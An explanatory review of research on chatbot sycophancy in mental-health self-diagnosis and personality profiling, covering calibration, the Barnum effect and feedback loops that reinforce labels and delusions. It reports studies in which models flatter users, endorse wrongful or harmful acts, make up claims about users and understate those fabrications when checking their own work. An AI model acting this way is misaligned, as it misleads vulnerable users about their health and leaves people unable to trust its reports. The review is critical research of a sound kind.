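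*BASIL* (2025) measures sycophancy against this kind of calculation. The user's opinion made estimates worse when models had already adjusted their estimates too much in response to the evidence, but often happened to make them more accurate when models had adjusted too little.

The user also has to judge how strongly the chatbot's agreement supports the diagnosis. In the example, someone who takes it as an independent opinion and doubles the odds again would go from 18% to 31%. But if the chatbot agrees because of what the user wrote, the user is counting the same belief twice. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that this can mislead even a perfectly rational person who doesn't know that the chatbot's answers lean toward their own view.

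### When the user is right

A model that resists false beliefs may also resist correct ones. In the study by Manoranjan and colleagues, some patients argued for the right diagnosis. On the exam cases, their arguments moved Claude Sonnet 5 from a wrong diagnosis to the right one in 6.7% of conversations. Since about 40% of its first diagnoses were wrong, patients corrected only about one in six of its errors. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 accepted nearly three out of four such corrections, but it accepted plausible falsehoods almost as often.

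Patients could even argue Claude out of a diagnosis they agreed with. When Claude had already made the correct diagnosis and the patient believed it too, Claude still ranked it first at the end of only 75.0% of conversations, compared with 79.4% when the patient believed in a plausible alternative. Claude probably gave way because some of the patients followed scripts that told them to object to its diagnosis, whatever it was.

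Like the most persuasive character in the study, many real patients with rare diseases wait years for a diagnosis and meet doctors who dismiss them. A model trained to discount such stories would fail these patients again. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan note that women with ADHD are also more likely than men to be diagnosed late or not at all, so a woman who suggests to a chatbot that she has ADHD may have noticed something her doctors missed.

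In the ADHD study, chatbots showed little sign of dismissing people with a good case. When users gave facts that supported ADHD, the typical answer by the last message was that ADHD was likely but needed a formal assessment. But the users in these scenarios supplied the relevant history without being asked, and a chatbot could still wrongly dismiss someone who leaves it out.

### Agreement that sounds like support

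Stanford University (2026) describes research by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic models agreed with users in neutral, academic language and rarely told them outright that they were right. Participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as equally objective, so users may not notice the sycophancy even though it affects how they see themselves and others.

Agreement can also take the form of sympathy. *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose constant exhaustion makes them think they are "just a useless person". The reply suggests that the user may be "limited" and should stop getting into situations that "prove it over and over". This gentle-sounding reply accepts the user's harsh verdict and bases advice on it. A supportive reply could have taken the exhaustion seriously while questioning the conclusion.

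Automated checks can also miss harmful replies. Han and colleagues collected 500 messages, each with a harmful, a neutral and a helpful reply matched for length and supportive wording. A language model that rated the replies against a set of criteria scored only .35 at detecting the harmful ones, measured by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and non-harmful replies. If one reply in three is harmful, an evaluator that labeled every reply harmless would score .40. The researchers' own method, which tracks changes in emotion and distorted thinking, scored .65, which is much better but still leaves many errors.

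A disclaimer doesn't solve the problem. Qin and colleagues point out that a chatbot can say it can't diagnose anyone and still treat ADHD as the obvious explanation in the rest of its answer. An answer can also mislead by opening with the user's preferred conclusion and putting the important reservation later or in brackets, because someone who reads only the first few sentences would take away the wrong message. *FIGS* (2026), a test designed to detect sycophancy without penalising empathy, has a rule for such answers.

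Manoranjan and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and colleagues in which models trained to be warmer validated incorrect beliefs more often. People who ask about their mental health may well prefer a warm chatbot, so they could be choosing one more likely to agree with them.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to ask a question instead of making a statement. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of users' messages and found that models were more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions. Sycophancy also rose when users sounded more certain or wrote in the first person. Having the model turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling it not to be sycophantic. Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers* puts the reduction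 in sycophancy at 24%, in a test of 440 prompt variations on models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Rephrasing "I'm sure I have borderline personality disorder" as "Do I have borderline personality disorder?" would remove the certainty but keep the label. Asking "What could explain these mood swings?" would remove the label as well, which ought to help more, but the effect on psychiatric self-diagnoses is unknown. Neither question supplies the symptoms that the user left out.

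Shapira and colleagues found that telling models not to defer to the user also made them less likely to accept answers from reliable sources. The two effects were closely correlated (.87 for the commercial models).

They found the same trade-off between models on a set of questions, half of which had a wrong first answer and a correct suggestion. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Yet Sonnet 5 resisted the simulated patients best, so a model's result on one test of sycophancy is a poor guide to its result on another.

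Training can avoid this stubbornness, at least where the right answer is clear. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes a study of illogical requests for false information about medicines. When the researchers told GPT models that they could refuse and had them recall the relevant facts first, the models refused and gave the correct reason in 94% of cases. After further training, two models refused 99% to 100% of such requests and did as well as before on ten tests of general and medical knowledge. Training a model to handle self-diagnoses is harder because some are correct and the model often can't tell which.

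Warning users about sycophancy seems to do little. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, which Manoranjan and colleagues cite, warnings changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

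## Whether confidence and a feeling of recognition track accuracy

Most people who get a verdict from a chatbot have no clinical interview to check it against, so they judge it by how confident the chatbot sounds and how well the description seems to fit them. Either can be high even when the verdict is inaccurate.

### What justified confidence would look like

Calibration measures how closely a chatbot's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives a hundred verdicts with 80% confidence and 80 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration is simple to check for yes-or-no verdicts, but a score such as 62 out of 100 will hardly ever be exactly right. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) therefore count a score as correct if it falls within a set margin, for example 10 points.

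To be useful, a chatbot's confidence has to be well calibrated and also higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. A chatbot that puts 60% of people on the correct side of the median could tell all of them that it was 60% sure. It would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could tell from its confidence whether they were among the 40% with a wrong verdict.

The correlation between a model's scores and self-reports determines how sure the model should be that someone is above the median. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution,

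justified confidence = Φ(r × z / √(1 − r²))

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the model's score for that person exceeds its average score, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value.

| Model's score for the person | r = .12 | r = .27 | r = .44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Half a standard deviation above | 52% | 56% | 60% |
| One standard deviation above | 55% | 61% | 69% |
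| Two standard deviations above | 60% | 71% | 84% |

A correlation of .27 could justify 80% confidence only for people the model scored about three standard deviations above average, roughly one person in 700.

### High confidence in poor scores

Piastra and Catellani, in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, asked GPT-4o for a score on each Big Five trait and for its confidence in that score, from 0 to 1. They used 2,347 essays in which students wrote down their thoughts for 20 minutes, and the Twitter messages of 294 people. All the writers had filled in a personality questionnaire. The table gives the Twitter results.

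| Trait | Average confidence | Correlation with self-report | Correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .80 | .10 | 53% |
| Openness | .79 | −.03 | 49% |
| Neuroticism | .70 | .27 | 59% |
| Conscientiousness | .66 | .22 | 57% |
| Agreeableness | .66 | .11 | 54% |

(The last column applies the formula from the first section to the correlations.)

GPT-4o was most confident about extraversion and openness, where its scores barely correlated with the self-reports. In the essays, it was instead most confident about neuroticism, at .82. It ranked the students slightly better on that trait than on the others, with a correlation of .29, but it rated them far too neurotic. On a scale from −.5 to +.5, its scores averaged .36, while the students' own averaged −.01.

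GPT-4o was also more confident when it gave higher scores, and those scores were less accurate. Its confidence may have reflected how many signs of a trait it found. An essay full of worries seems to show neuroticism, but many calm students also write such essays when they spend 20 minutes writing down whatever crosses their minds.

The prompt didn't define how close a score had to be to count as right, so these confidence values can't be checked for strict calibration. Even so, they should have been higher where the scores were more accurate, but they weren't.

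### Confidence in diagnoses

Most other direct evidence on confidence comes from medicine in general. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, all now old, on exam questions from five specialties, including psychiatry. On average, the models were 76.1% confident when they were right and 74.4% confident when they were wrong. GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, had the largest gap, at 5.4 percentage points. Weaker models tended to be more confident than stronger ones.

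Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that across a range of tasks, models were most overconfident on difficult tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. This pattern is expected when a model's confidence hardly changes with difficulty.

In a study of diagnosis, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), the model's confidence also stayed high when its accuracy fell. In most conditions, it chose the right answer every time, with an average confidence of 75% to 85%. When a case combined moderate signs of Alzheimer's disease with conflicting signs of depression, it was right in only four of nine trials, but its average confidence was still 73%. It was slightly more confident in its correct answers (76%) than in its wrong ones (70%). Nine trials are too few for a reliable error rate, but someone reading "about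 75% sure" could not have told whether the case was one the model always got right or one it got wrong more than half the time.

Judging personality from a few pages of text is hard, so these results suggest that a chatbot would be overconfident in its profile of a user. More capable models don't necessarily avoid this. Wang and colleagues had eight models rate texts, rather than the people who wrote them, on 14 qualities such as emotion and politeness, and compared the ratings with human ones. GPT-5-mini's rankings were closest to the human ones, with a correlation of .61, but its stated confidence differed from its actual success rate by an average of 47 percentage points.

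Some users ask the same question again to see whether the answer changes, but a model can make the same mistake every time. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this check, using agreement between repeated answers to measure confidence. For seven of the eight models, this agreement matched the success rate even less closely than stated confidence did.

Wang and colleagues corrected the confidence values afterwards by comparing them with human ratings, which brought the average gap for some methods below 3 points. But most of these corrections worked by giving nearly every answer the same confidence, so the corrected values no longer helped identify wrong answers.

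### When there is too little to go on

Piastra and Catellani gave GPT-4o fewer and fewer of each person's Twitter messages to see whether it became less confident as the evidence ran out. The correlations between its scores and people's self-reports fell towards zero. Its confidence also fell, but it remained fairly high even when the scores had become worthless.

The prompt didn't allow GPT-4o to decline. Chatbots can be more careful when they answer in their own words. In Qin and colleagues' ADHD study, the chatbots seldom overstated the case for ADHD when replying to users' first messages, which averaged only 16 words.

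When asked for personalised writing, language models often make claims about the user that they have no good basis for. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users, such as their job and a hobby, and asked for something personal, for example a dating profile or an account of what stresses the user most. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, checked each claim against the three facts, and it agreed with a human checker on 95% of a sample. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims had no basis in the facts or relied on a stereotype.

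Some of the tasks were hard to complete without making things up. The models made unsupported claims 59% of the time when asked to describe the user's apartment, compared with 27% when asked to choose a birthday gift. A user who asks for "a deep portrait of who I really am" may get a similar result, because the chatbot is asked for a full portrait however little it knows about the user.

The models then checked their own claims. Qwen3-8B, a small model, marked 13% of its claims as unsupported, whereas the outside check found 49%. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 20% and 45%. The models that reported the fewest unsupported claims tended to make the most, although with only 12 models this could be chance. Each model was still better than chance at telling its supported claims from its unsupported ones, with an AUROC between .58 and .83. Asking a chatbot which parts of a profile are guesses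 may therefore help find the weakest parts, but the parts it doesn't mention may be guesses too.

### One sketch for 39 students

It was known long before language models existed that the feeling that a description fits can mislead. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) describes a trick he played on the 39 students in his introductory psychology class. They filled in a questionnaire about their hobbies, hopes and ideals, and a week later each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were all identical, and Forer had taken most of the 13 statements in them from an astrology book sold at a newsstand.

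Before they learned this, the students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for an average of 4.26. They also rated the questionnaire, which had not been used to produce the sketch, at 4.31 on average. This tendency to accept general statements as accurate descriptions of oneself in particular is now called the Barnum effect.

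The trick worked because the statements were mostly true. The average student marked 10.2 of the 13 as true, and 38 of the 39 agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves. Forer objected that such a statement describes nearly everyone. People differ in how self-critical they are, and the sketch left that out.

The students' opinion of the questionnaire also depended little on how many statements they accepted. The most sceptical student accepted only five and gave the sketch a 2, but still rated the questionnaire 4. Similarly, a chatbot user who finds a few strikingly accurate statements in a profile may come to trust the chatbot's next verdict, whatever it is about.

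In a much larger version of the exercise, 2,269 psychology students took a fake test online before their first course on psychological measurement. According to *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024), 85% rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% would be willing to use it as psychologists.

The effect grows when a description seems to rest on more personal information. SciTechDaily describes an experiment in which the average rating of the same text rose from 3.24 to 3.76 when people had supplied more details about their birth. A chatbot's months of stored conversations might have a similar effect. Unlike a birth date, they contain real information about the user, but they could still make a generic sentence more convincing without making it more accurate.

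### A chatbot profile, sentence by sentence

Imagine that a chatbot gives a user this profile:

"You set high standards and can be your own harshest critic. You enjoy company but need time alone to recharge. You notice patterns other people miss. You tend to put off dull tasks until the deadline is close. You make up your mind quickly and rarely change it. You worry more than four in five people your age."

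| Sentence | Whom it fits | Flattering? | What could prove it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| High standards, harsh self-critic | Nearly everyone | Yes, since even the fault comes from a virtue | Hardly anything |
| Company and time alone | Nearly everyone | Mildly | Only a life entirely with or without other people |
| Notices patterns others miss | Anyone who would like it to be true | Very | A test taken by many people |
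| Puts off dull tasks | Most people | No | A record of work finished early |
| Decides quickly, rarely changes course | A minority | It depends on the reader | Friends' accounts of past decisions |
| Worries more than four in five | One person in five | No | A questionnaire with norms for the age group |

The second sentence covers both introverts and extraverts. Forer's sketch had a similar statement, which 34 of the 39 students accepted. The third is hard to reject because people don't know which patterns they have missed. The fourth makes the profile sound frank because flatterers don't usually mention procrastination, but the fault is so common that the claim is unlikely to be wrong.

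If each of the first four sentences independently fits 90% of people, a random stranger has a 66% chance of accepting all four. If the fifth fits 30% of people and the sixth 20%, also independently, only 6% of strangers match both. Only these last two sentences do much to distinguish this user from other people, and they are also the most likely to be wrong.

A user who asks "Does this sound like me?" about the whole profile will probably say yes because of the first four statements. Forer concluded that people are more easily misled when they judge a whole sketch than when they judge each statement separately. A profile can also seem perceptive merely because its parts fit together.

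The share of statements that people accept also can't, on its own, distinguish a good profile from a generic one. Forer's students accepted 79% of statements that were not written for them individually. In the study described earlier, ChatGPT users rated 77% of the conclusions drawn from their own chats as accurate. Many of those conclusions were much more specific than Forer's statements, so the similar percentages don't mean that the two sets were equally empty.

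### Pleasant predictions and agreeable assistants

*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people believe made-up predictions that supposedly come from an AI. The 238 participants gave their date, time and place of birth, took a short personality test and played a ten-round investment game with virtual money. Each then read three predictions about their future investing, attributed to astrology, personality psychology and an AI model. The researchers had written the predictions in advance, with variations by ChatGPT. Half of the participants read that they were rational investors who could expect above-average returns, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average.

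*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024) reports that people found flattering predictions more valid, personalised, reliable and useful than unflattering ones. Among the study's reference group, women with a bachelor's degree, the flattering AI prediction scored 5.10 out of 7 for validity. The astrological version scored 0.66 points lower, and the one from personality psychology scored about the same as the AI's. Unflattering predictions scored 1.19 points lower than flattering ones whatever their supposed source, which puts the AI's at about 3.9, just below the neutral point.

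Some of this 1.19-point difference may be justified, because the positive prediction was right more often if most participants invested rationally. Nobody checked whether they did, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference is due to flattery. It does show that people believe predictions made without any analysis of their behaviour.

Participants who did well on reasoning puzzles and enjoyed thinking were not significantly more sceptical, and neither were those who said they knew a lot about AI prediction. Interest in the topic had a clearer effect, with each extra point on a five-point scale raising the validity rating by 0.27. People who ask a chatbot about their own personality are presumably very interested in the answer, so they may also be inclined to rate it as more valid.

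"Positive" may mean something different in mental health. Someone who has struggled for years without an explanation may welcome a diagnosis of ADHD and be disappointed to hear that nothing suggests a disorder. The experiment was about investing and didn't test this.

Users' ratings of a whole assistant can be just as misleading. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four assistants by giving GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. One was told to put accuracy first, two were told to be agreeable to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers to factual questions, the accuracy-first assistant was right 81.9% of the time, the one with no special instructions 59.6% and the most agreeable one 8.7%.

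About 400 people then each used one of the assistants to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails. They found the accurate assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. They hadn't seen the factual test, so they were judging the assistants' manner. A developer who relied on their ratings would have rejected the assistant that best withstood pressure. The two agreeable assistants didn't get significantly better ratings than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users a good deal.

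### Different scores, equal approval

*Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, a small study at the University of Tartu, offers the most direct comparison of recognition and accuracy. Its 33 participants had 20 brief conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, each built around a question such as how they had handled a recent mistake. A second model read all the transcripts and scored the Big Five. The participants then filled in the 50-item IPIP questionnaire and rated how accurate each method's scores were.

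The two sets of scores correlated at .38 for agreeableness, .42 for conscientiousness, .44 for neuroticism, .46 for openness and .58 for extraversion. These are good results for a chatbot, but they are imprecise because the sample was so small. The .38, for example, is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from .04 to .64. The average scores from the two methods differed significantly for agreeableness and extraversion. Yet participants rated both profiles about 4 out of 5 on every trait, with no significant difference between them.

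The researchers are right to interpret this as a sign that users find the chatbot's profiles as accurate as the questionnaire's, but it doesn't show that the profiles are accurate. The average correlation between the two methods was .46, so by the formula from the first section, they would place a person on opposite sides of the median about 35% of the time. When they do, at least one must be wrong about where that person stands, but the participants were about equally satisfied with both.

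One reason may be that a score of 58 out of 100 for openness means little to someone who doesn't know how other people score, so a 67 might have seemed just as fitting. The participants also differed in how generous they were, and those who found the questionnaire accurate tended to find the chatbot accurate too. Nobody rated a stranger's profile for comparison, so there is no way to know whether 4 out of 5 is a high rating. Forer's sketch got slightly more on a similar scale.

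The researchers also call the scores for the other three traits statistically equivalent because the two methods' averages didn't differ significantly. With 33 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference, as they acknowledge for conscientiousness. Even if the averages were identical, the two methods could still disagree about every individual.

### Picking one's own profile

A better test would show people several profiles, only one of them their own, and ask them to find it. Generic statements wouldn't help them choose, because they fit every profile equally well. If each person saw their own profile and four written about strangers, guessing would succeed 20% of the time. If 100 people took the test, 28 or more correct choices would be good evidence that the profiles contained something specific to the person described.

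*Science versus the stars* (2008) tested whether 52 students could recognize their own personality summaries. Each student received a real and a bogus summary based on a Big Five questionnaire, and a real and a bogus one based on their astrological chart. The students picked out their real questionnaire summary more often than chance, but not their real astrological one. When they only rated accuracy, both the questionnaire and astrological summaries benefited from the Barnum effect.

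People shown a good chatbot profile of themselves alongside someone else's would still often pick the wrong one. Suppose that the five traits are independent, that people know their own scores perfectly, and that they choose whichever profile is closer to those scores. If a model's scores correlated with self-reports at .44, about three in four people would pick their own profile. At .12, fewer than six in ten would, compared with five in ten by guessing.

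Researchers would have to remove any details from the chatbot's profiles, such as a job or a cat, that would alone let users recognise their own. They would also have to match the profiles for length and warmth, and take the strangers' profiles from people of similar age and background. Otherwise, a student choosing between a student's profile and a pensioner's could pick the right one without any help from the personality scores.

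### What recognition is worth

It would be odd to dismiss people's judgment of a profile while treating their questionnaire answers as the standard, since both draw on what they know about themselves. The students who picked out their real questionnaire profiles showed that recognition carries some information, though those profiles came from their own answers and may have been easier to recognise than a chatbot's inferences would be. Forer's students also used some judgment. Only 12 of the 39 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic, and those who accepted more statements tended to rate the sketch higher.

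Questionnaires also rely on self-knowledge, but people answer the same questions before seeing any verdict, and the researcher compares each person's answers with those of others. Someone reading a chatbot's profile of them sees the conclusion first, looks for memories that fit it, and has only their own life to compare it with.

The more often people accept false statements about themselves, the weaker the evidence a user's agreement provides that a statement is true. Suppose a statement has a 50% chance of being true, and people accept 90% of true statements about themselves and 70% of false ones. If a user accepts the statement, the chance that it is true rises only to 56%, whereas a rejection lowers it to 25%. At these rates, users have better reason to doubt the parts of a profile they reject than to trust the parts they recognise.

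## What these verdicts do to people's understanding of themselves

Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user that they have ADHD. The user accepts this, starts to notice every lost key, and decides that ADHD explains their bad school reports. They stop applying for jobs that involve paperwork. Months later they give the chatbot an account of their life that fits the diagnosis throughout, which makes it even more likely to agree. No study appears to have followed chatbot users through this whole sequence. There is evidence on most of the steps, but much of it comes from studies that didn't involve chatbots.

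| Step | Evidence from AI users | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the verdict | Some, from profiles of communication style | An ADHD workshop, false feedback |
| Noticing what fits | None known | Little, and mostly negative |
| Reinterpreting the past | None known | False genetic test results |
| Changing behaviour | After talk about conflicts, not diagnoses | Mixed |
| Returning with a firmer story | Chat logs of people with delusions | Only a simulation |

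### Accepting the verdict

People don't simply believe what an AI model concludes about them. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026) had OpenAI's o1 model read 90 days of work chats and meeting transcripts from 20 employees of one organisation. The model rated each person on 92 statements about their communication style, such as "I like to talk a lot". The employees rated themselves before reviewing the model's ratings and the passages those ratings were based on.

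Participants agreed with the model in 141 of the 411 reviews. In the other 270, they kept their own rating 142 times, adopted the model's 31 times, chose a rating in between 42 times, and reached no clear decision 55 times. So when they disagreed with the model and reached a clear decision, they moved towards its rating about a third of the time. One participant considered the model's assessment better than their own.

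Some of these changes may have been corrections, since the passages reminded people of things they had forgotten. But the model had instructions to find two to five examples of each quality, and almost anyone will have written a few well-organised messages in three months. The model's ratings of how structured people were averaged 1.39 points higher than their own on a five-point scale, and the two sets of ratings ranked the 20 people differently (the correlation was −.16). Yet two participants who saw examples of their structured messages concluded that they had underrated themselves. The study didn't check whether anyone still thought so a week later.

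A diagnosis is a bigger claim than a rating for tidiness, and the best evidence on whether healthy people will adopt one comes from a workshop experiment. In *Inform and do no harm*, Sandra, Segal and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 215 people aged 18 to 25, none with a psychiatric diagnosis, to one of three workshops: one on ADHD, one on sleep, and one that combined the ADHD material with ten minutes on how expecting symptoms can make people misread normal experiences. The ADHD workshop included statistics, "hidden signs" and a video of an advocate describing her own diagnosis. Participants then wrote about whether they recognised the symptoms in themselves.

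| Workshop | Before | Straight after | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 28% | 58% | 52% |
| ADHD plus a warning about expectations | 26% | 41% | 35% |
| Sleep | 29% | 27% | 30% |

The table shows the share who gave at least 3 out of 5 to the statement "I believe I have ADHD". Since 3 is the middle of the scale, the rise from 28% to 58% includes some people who only went from disagreeing to being unsure. Sandra and colleagues call these self-diagnoses false, but a few participants may have had ADHD, because the researchers screened them with a questionnaire rather than interviews and admitted people who scored somewhat above its usual threshold. The workshop still very likely caused the difference, because participants were assigned at random.

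A chatbot can supply the same material using the user's own life as the example, which might make the suggestion stronger. The chatbot might weaken the suggestion if it asked when the problems began and what else could explain them. Sandra and colleagues propose adapting their ten-minute warning for chatbots, but nobody seems to have tried this.

False feedback has little effect on people who don't believe it. In *Overweight or about right?*, researchers told people they were heavier or slimmer than average. The feedback changed how the 101 people who found it credible saw their own weight, but not how the other 51 saw theirs. People also compare AI text about themselves with what they already think. Participants in *Rewriting the Self* (2026) read AI rewrites of their own accounts that described their situations more positively. They rated the rewrites 1.29 points lower than the originals,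 on a five-point scale, for how well they represented their current selves, and some toned down the positive language.

### Noticing symptoms and remembering them

Many participants in the ADHD workshop became more inclined to think they had the disorder, but the participants didn't report more symptoms a week later. Accepting a label may still lead people to look for experiences that match it. A week may be too short for reported symptoms to change, and the researchers had adapted a questionnaire that normally covers six months.

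A study of sleep scores also found no effect. Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, gave 54 healthy sleepers a false good or bad sleep score and told them it reflected how they usually slept. A week later, those with bad scores didn't describe their sleep as worse. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest effect.

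Memory seems easier to influence. In *Testing Positive for a Genetic Predisposition to Depression Magnifies Retrospective Memory*, Lebowitz and Ahn (2017) led randomly chosen people to believe they had a genetic predisposition to depression. These people then reported more depressive symptoms over the previous two weeks than the others did. This belief can't have changed the symptoms they had already had, so it must have changed how they remembered or described them.

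The same bias affects how people remember someone else's symptoms. In the three experiments of *Effects of genetic information on memory for severity of depressive symptoms*, participants who read about a character with mild depressive symptoms were more likely to misremember the symptoms as severe if the text mentioned a genetic predisposition. Clinicians with master's degrees made the same mistake.

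The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, asks about the same period that people misremembered after the false genetic result. If a chatbot tells someone they sound depressed and they then take the PHQ-9, the verdict may raise their score, and the score will then seem to confirm the verdict. Filling in the questionnaire first avoids this problem.

People may give a chatbot's opinion less weight than a genetic result, which looks like a laboratory finding. *Label matters*, a set of three experiments, found that the word "depression" made readers more convinced that a person had the condition only when they also read that a doctor had diagnosed it. It is unknown whether people treat a chatbot's verdict more like a doctor's diagnosis or more like a label alone, and this probably depends on how much they already trust the chatbot.

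### Agreement and behaviour

The strongest experiments on chatbot users are about conflicts with other people, not diagnoses. In a 2026 *Science* study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. The models approved 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points, because the figures for the three sets of messages were 48, 51 and 47, an average of about 49. On general requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time, so the models would have approved about 87%.

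For the second set, the researchers chose Reddit posts whose writers the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate was zero by design. The models approved in 51% of cases. The third set described harmful acts such as forging a signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to either approve or disapprove of their behaviour.

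| Outcome (seven-point scales) | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The figures are differences between people who got approval and people who got disapproval. In their messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50% after approval. People also trusted the approving chatbots more and were about 13% more willing to use them again.

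The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. Without one, the experiments can't show how much of the gap came from approval making people surer of themselves and how much came from criticism making them reconsider. The study also didn't follow people to find out whether they made up with anyone.

In the second experiment, some participants believed that a person had written the reply, and others believed that an AI had. Those who believed it was an AI trusted it less, but its approval influenced them just as much. A chatbot's approval may therefore make people more certain even if they know it is only a chatbot.

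These experiments concern whether someone behaved well in one quarrel, discussed in a single conversation. They don't show that an agreeable chatbot makes people accept a diagnosis, which involves a broader belief about what kind of person they are. A label could also improve or worsen someone's behaviour. Someone who attributes a forgotten birthday to ADHD may feel less need to apologise, or may apologise and set a reminder for next year.

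*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* comes closer to addressing self-understanding. After brief conversations with agreeable chatbots, people were more convinced that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. But agreeable chatbots don't always entrench people's views. An abstract reprinted by Human Progress describes an experiment with 1,500 participants in which AI advice on choices in economics and social science moved people, on average, away from their initial leanings, even though the model flattered them and favoured their side. One possible reason is that even a one-sided answer can mention something the user hadn't considered.

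Research is mixed on how people respond to diagnostic labels. In the randomised trial *Impact of alternative terminology for depression on help‐seeking intention*, the label "depression" made a condition seem more serious but changed no other outcome, including people's intention to seek help. Ahuvia and colleagues found in 2024 that students who called themselves depressed felt less control over their depression than others with equally severe symptoms. The label may have weakened their sense of control, or students who already felt powerless may have been more likely to adopt it.

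### Back to the chatbot with a firmer story

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user and a chatbot can strengthen each other's beliefs. The user voices a suspicion and the chatbot, which tends to agree, supports it. The user then writes with more conviction, and because the chatbot's replies depend on the conversation so far, its next one supports the suspicion more strongly. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion shared by two people.

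Their test was a simulation without human users. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worker whose team hadn't invited them to lunch, another played the chatbot, and a third rated how paranoid each message was. Across 300 conversations of ten turns each, paranoia in each side's messages predicted paranoia in the other's next message. But the researchers had told the chatbot which of six characters to play, and at least one of these was meant to reinforce paranoia. The simulation shows that the loop can occur between two copies of a model, but not how a person would respond.

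*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) looked for the loop in 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Most were contacted through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. Many believed that the chatbot was sentient or that they had made a great scientific or mystical discovery. A language model checked each message and judged that 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' endorsed a delusion.

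The researchers' statistical model gives every delusional message an influence on later messages that fades with each turn:

influence after n turns = β × e^(−λn)

Here β is the influence's initial strength and λ is how fast it fades. Influence is measured in log-odds, so an influence of 1 multiplies the odds of another delusional message by about 2.7.

| Influence | Initial strength (β) | Turns until it halves |
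|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

A typical user in this sample had about a 5% chance of writing a delusional message if there had been no earlier ones. One delusional message from the chatbot, at the full strength of its influence, would raise that chance to about 15%. A statistical model that left out the chatbot's influence on the user fitted the data significantly worse, which supports the idea of a loop between them.

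Mehta and colleagues stress that chatbots influenced users for longer than users influenced chatbots, but the chatbot's influence overtook the user's only after about two turns, when each raised the odds by less than a fifth. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages did more to keep delusions going, because it faded slowly and built up. A new chat without stored memories might therefore break the pattern, although the study didn't test this.

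The data don't show what caused what. If someone's mood rose over an evening, their messages and the chatbot's might both have become more extravagant without the chatbot causing the change. An experiment would give a clearer answer, but deliberately encouraging people's delusions would be unethical. Human raters also disagreed with the label on about a third of the user messages that the language model had marked as delusional.

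None of this research is about diagnostic labels. The loop could work the same way for a belief such as "I have borderline personality disorder", and a chatbot with memory might treat the label as an established fact in later chats. But such a belief is less far-fetched than the belief that a chatbot is sentient, and relatives or a doctor can more easily discuss it with the person.

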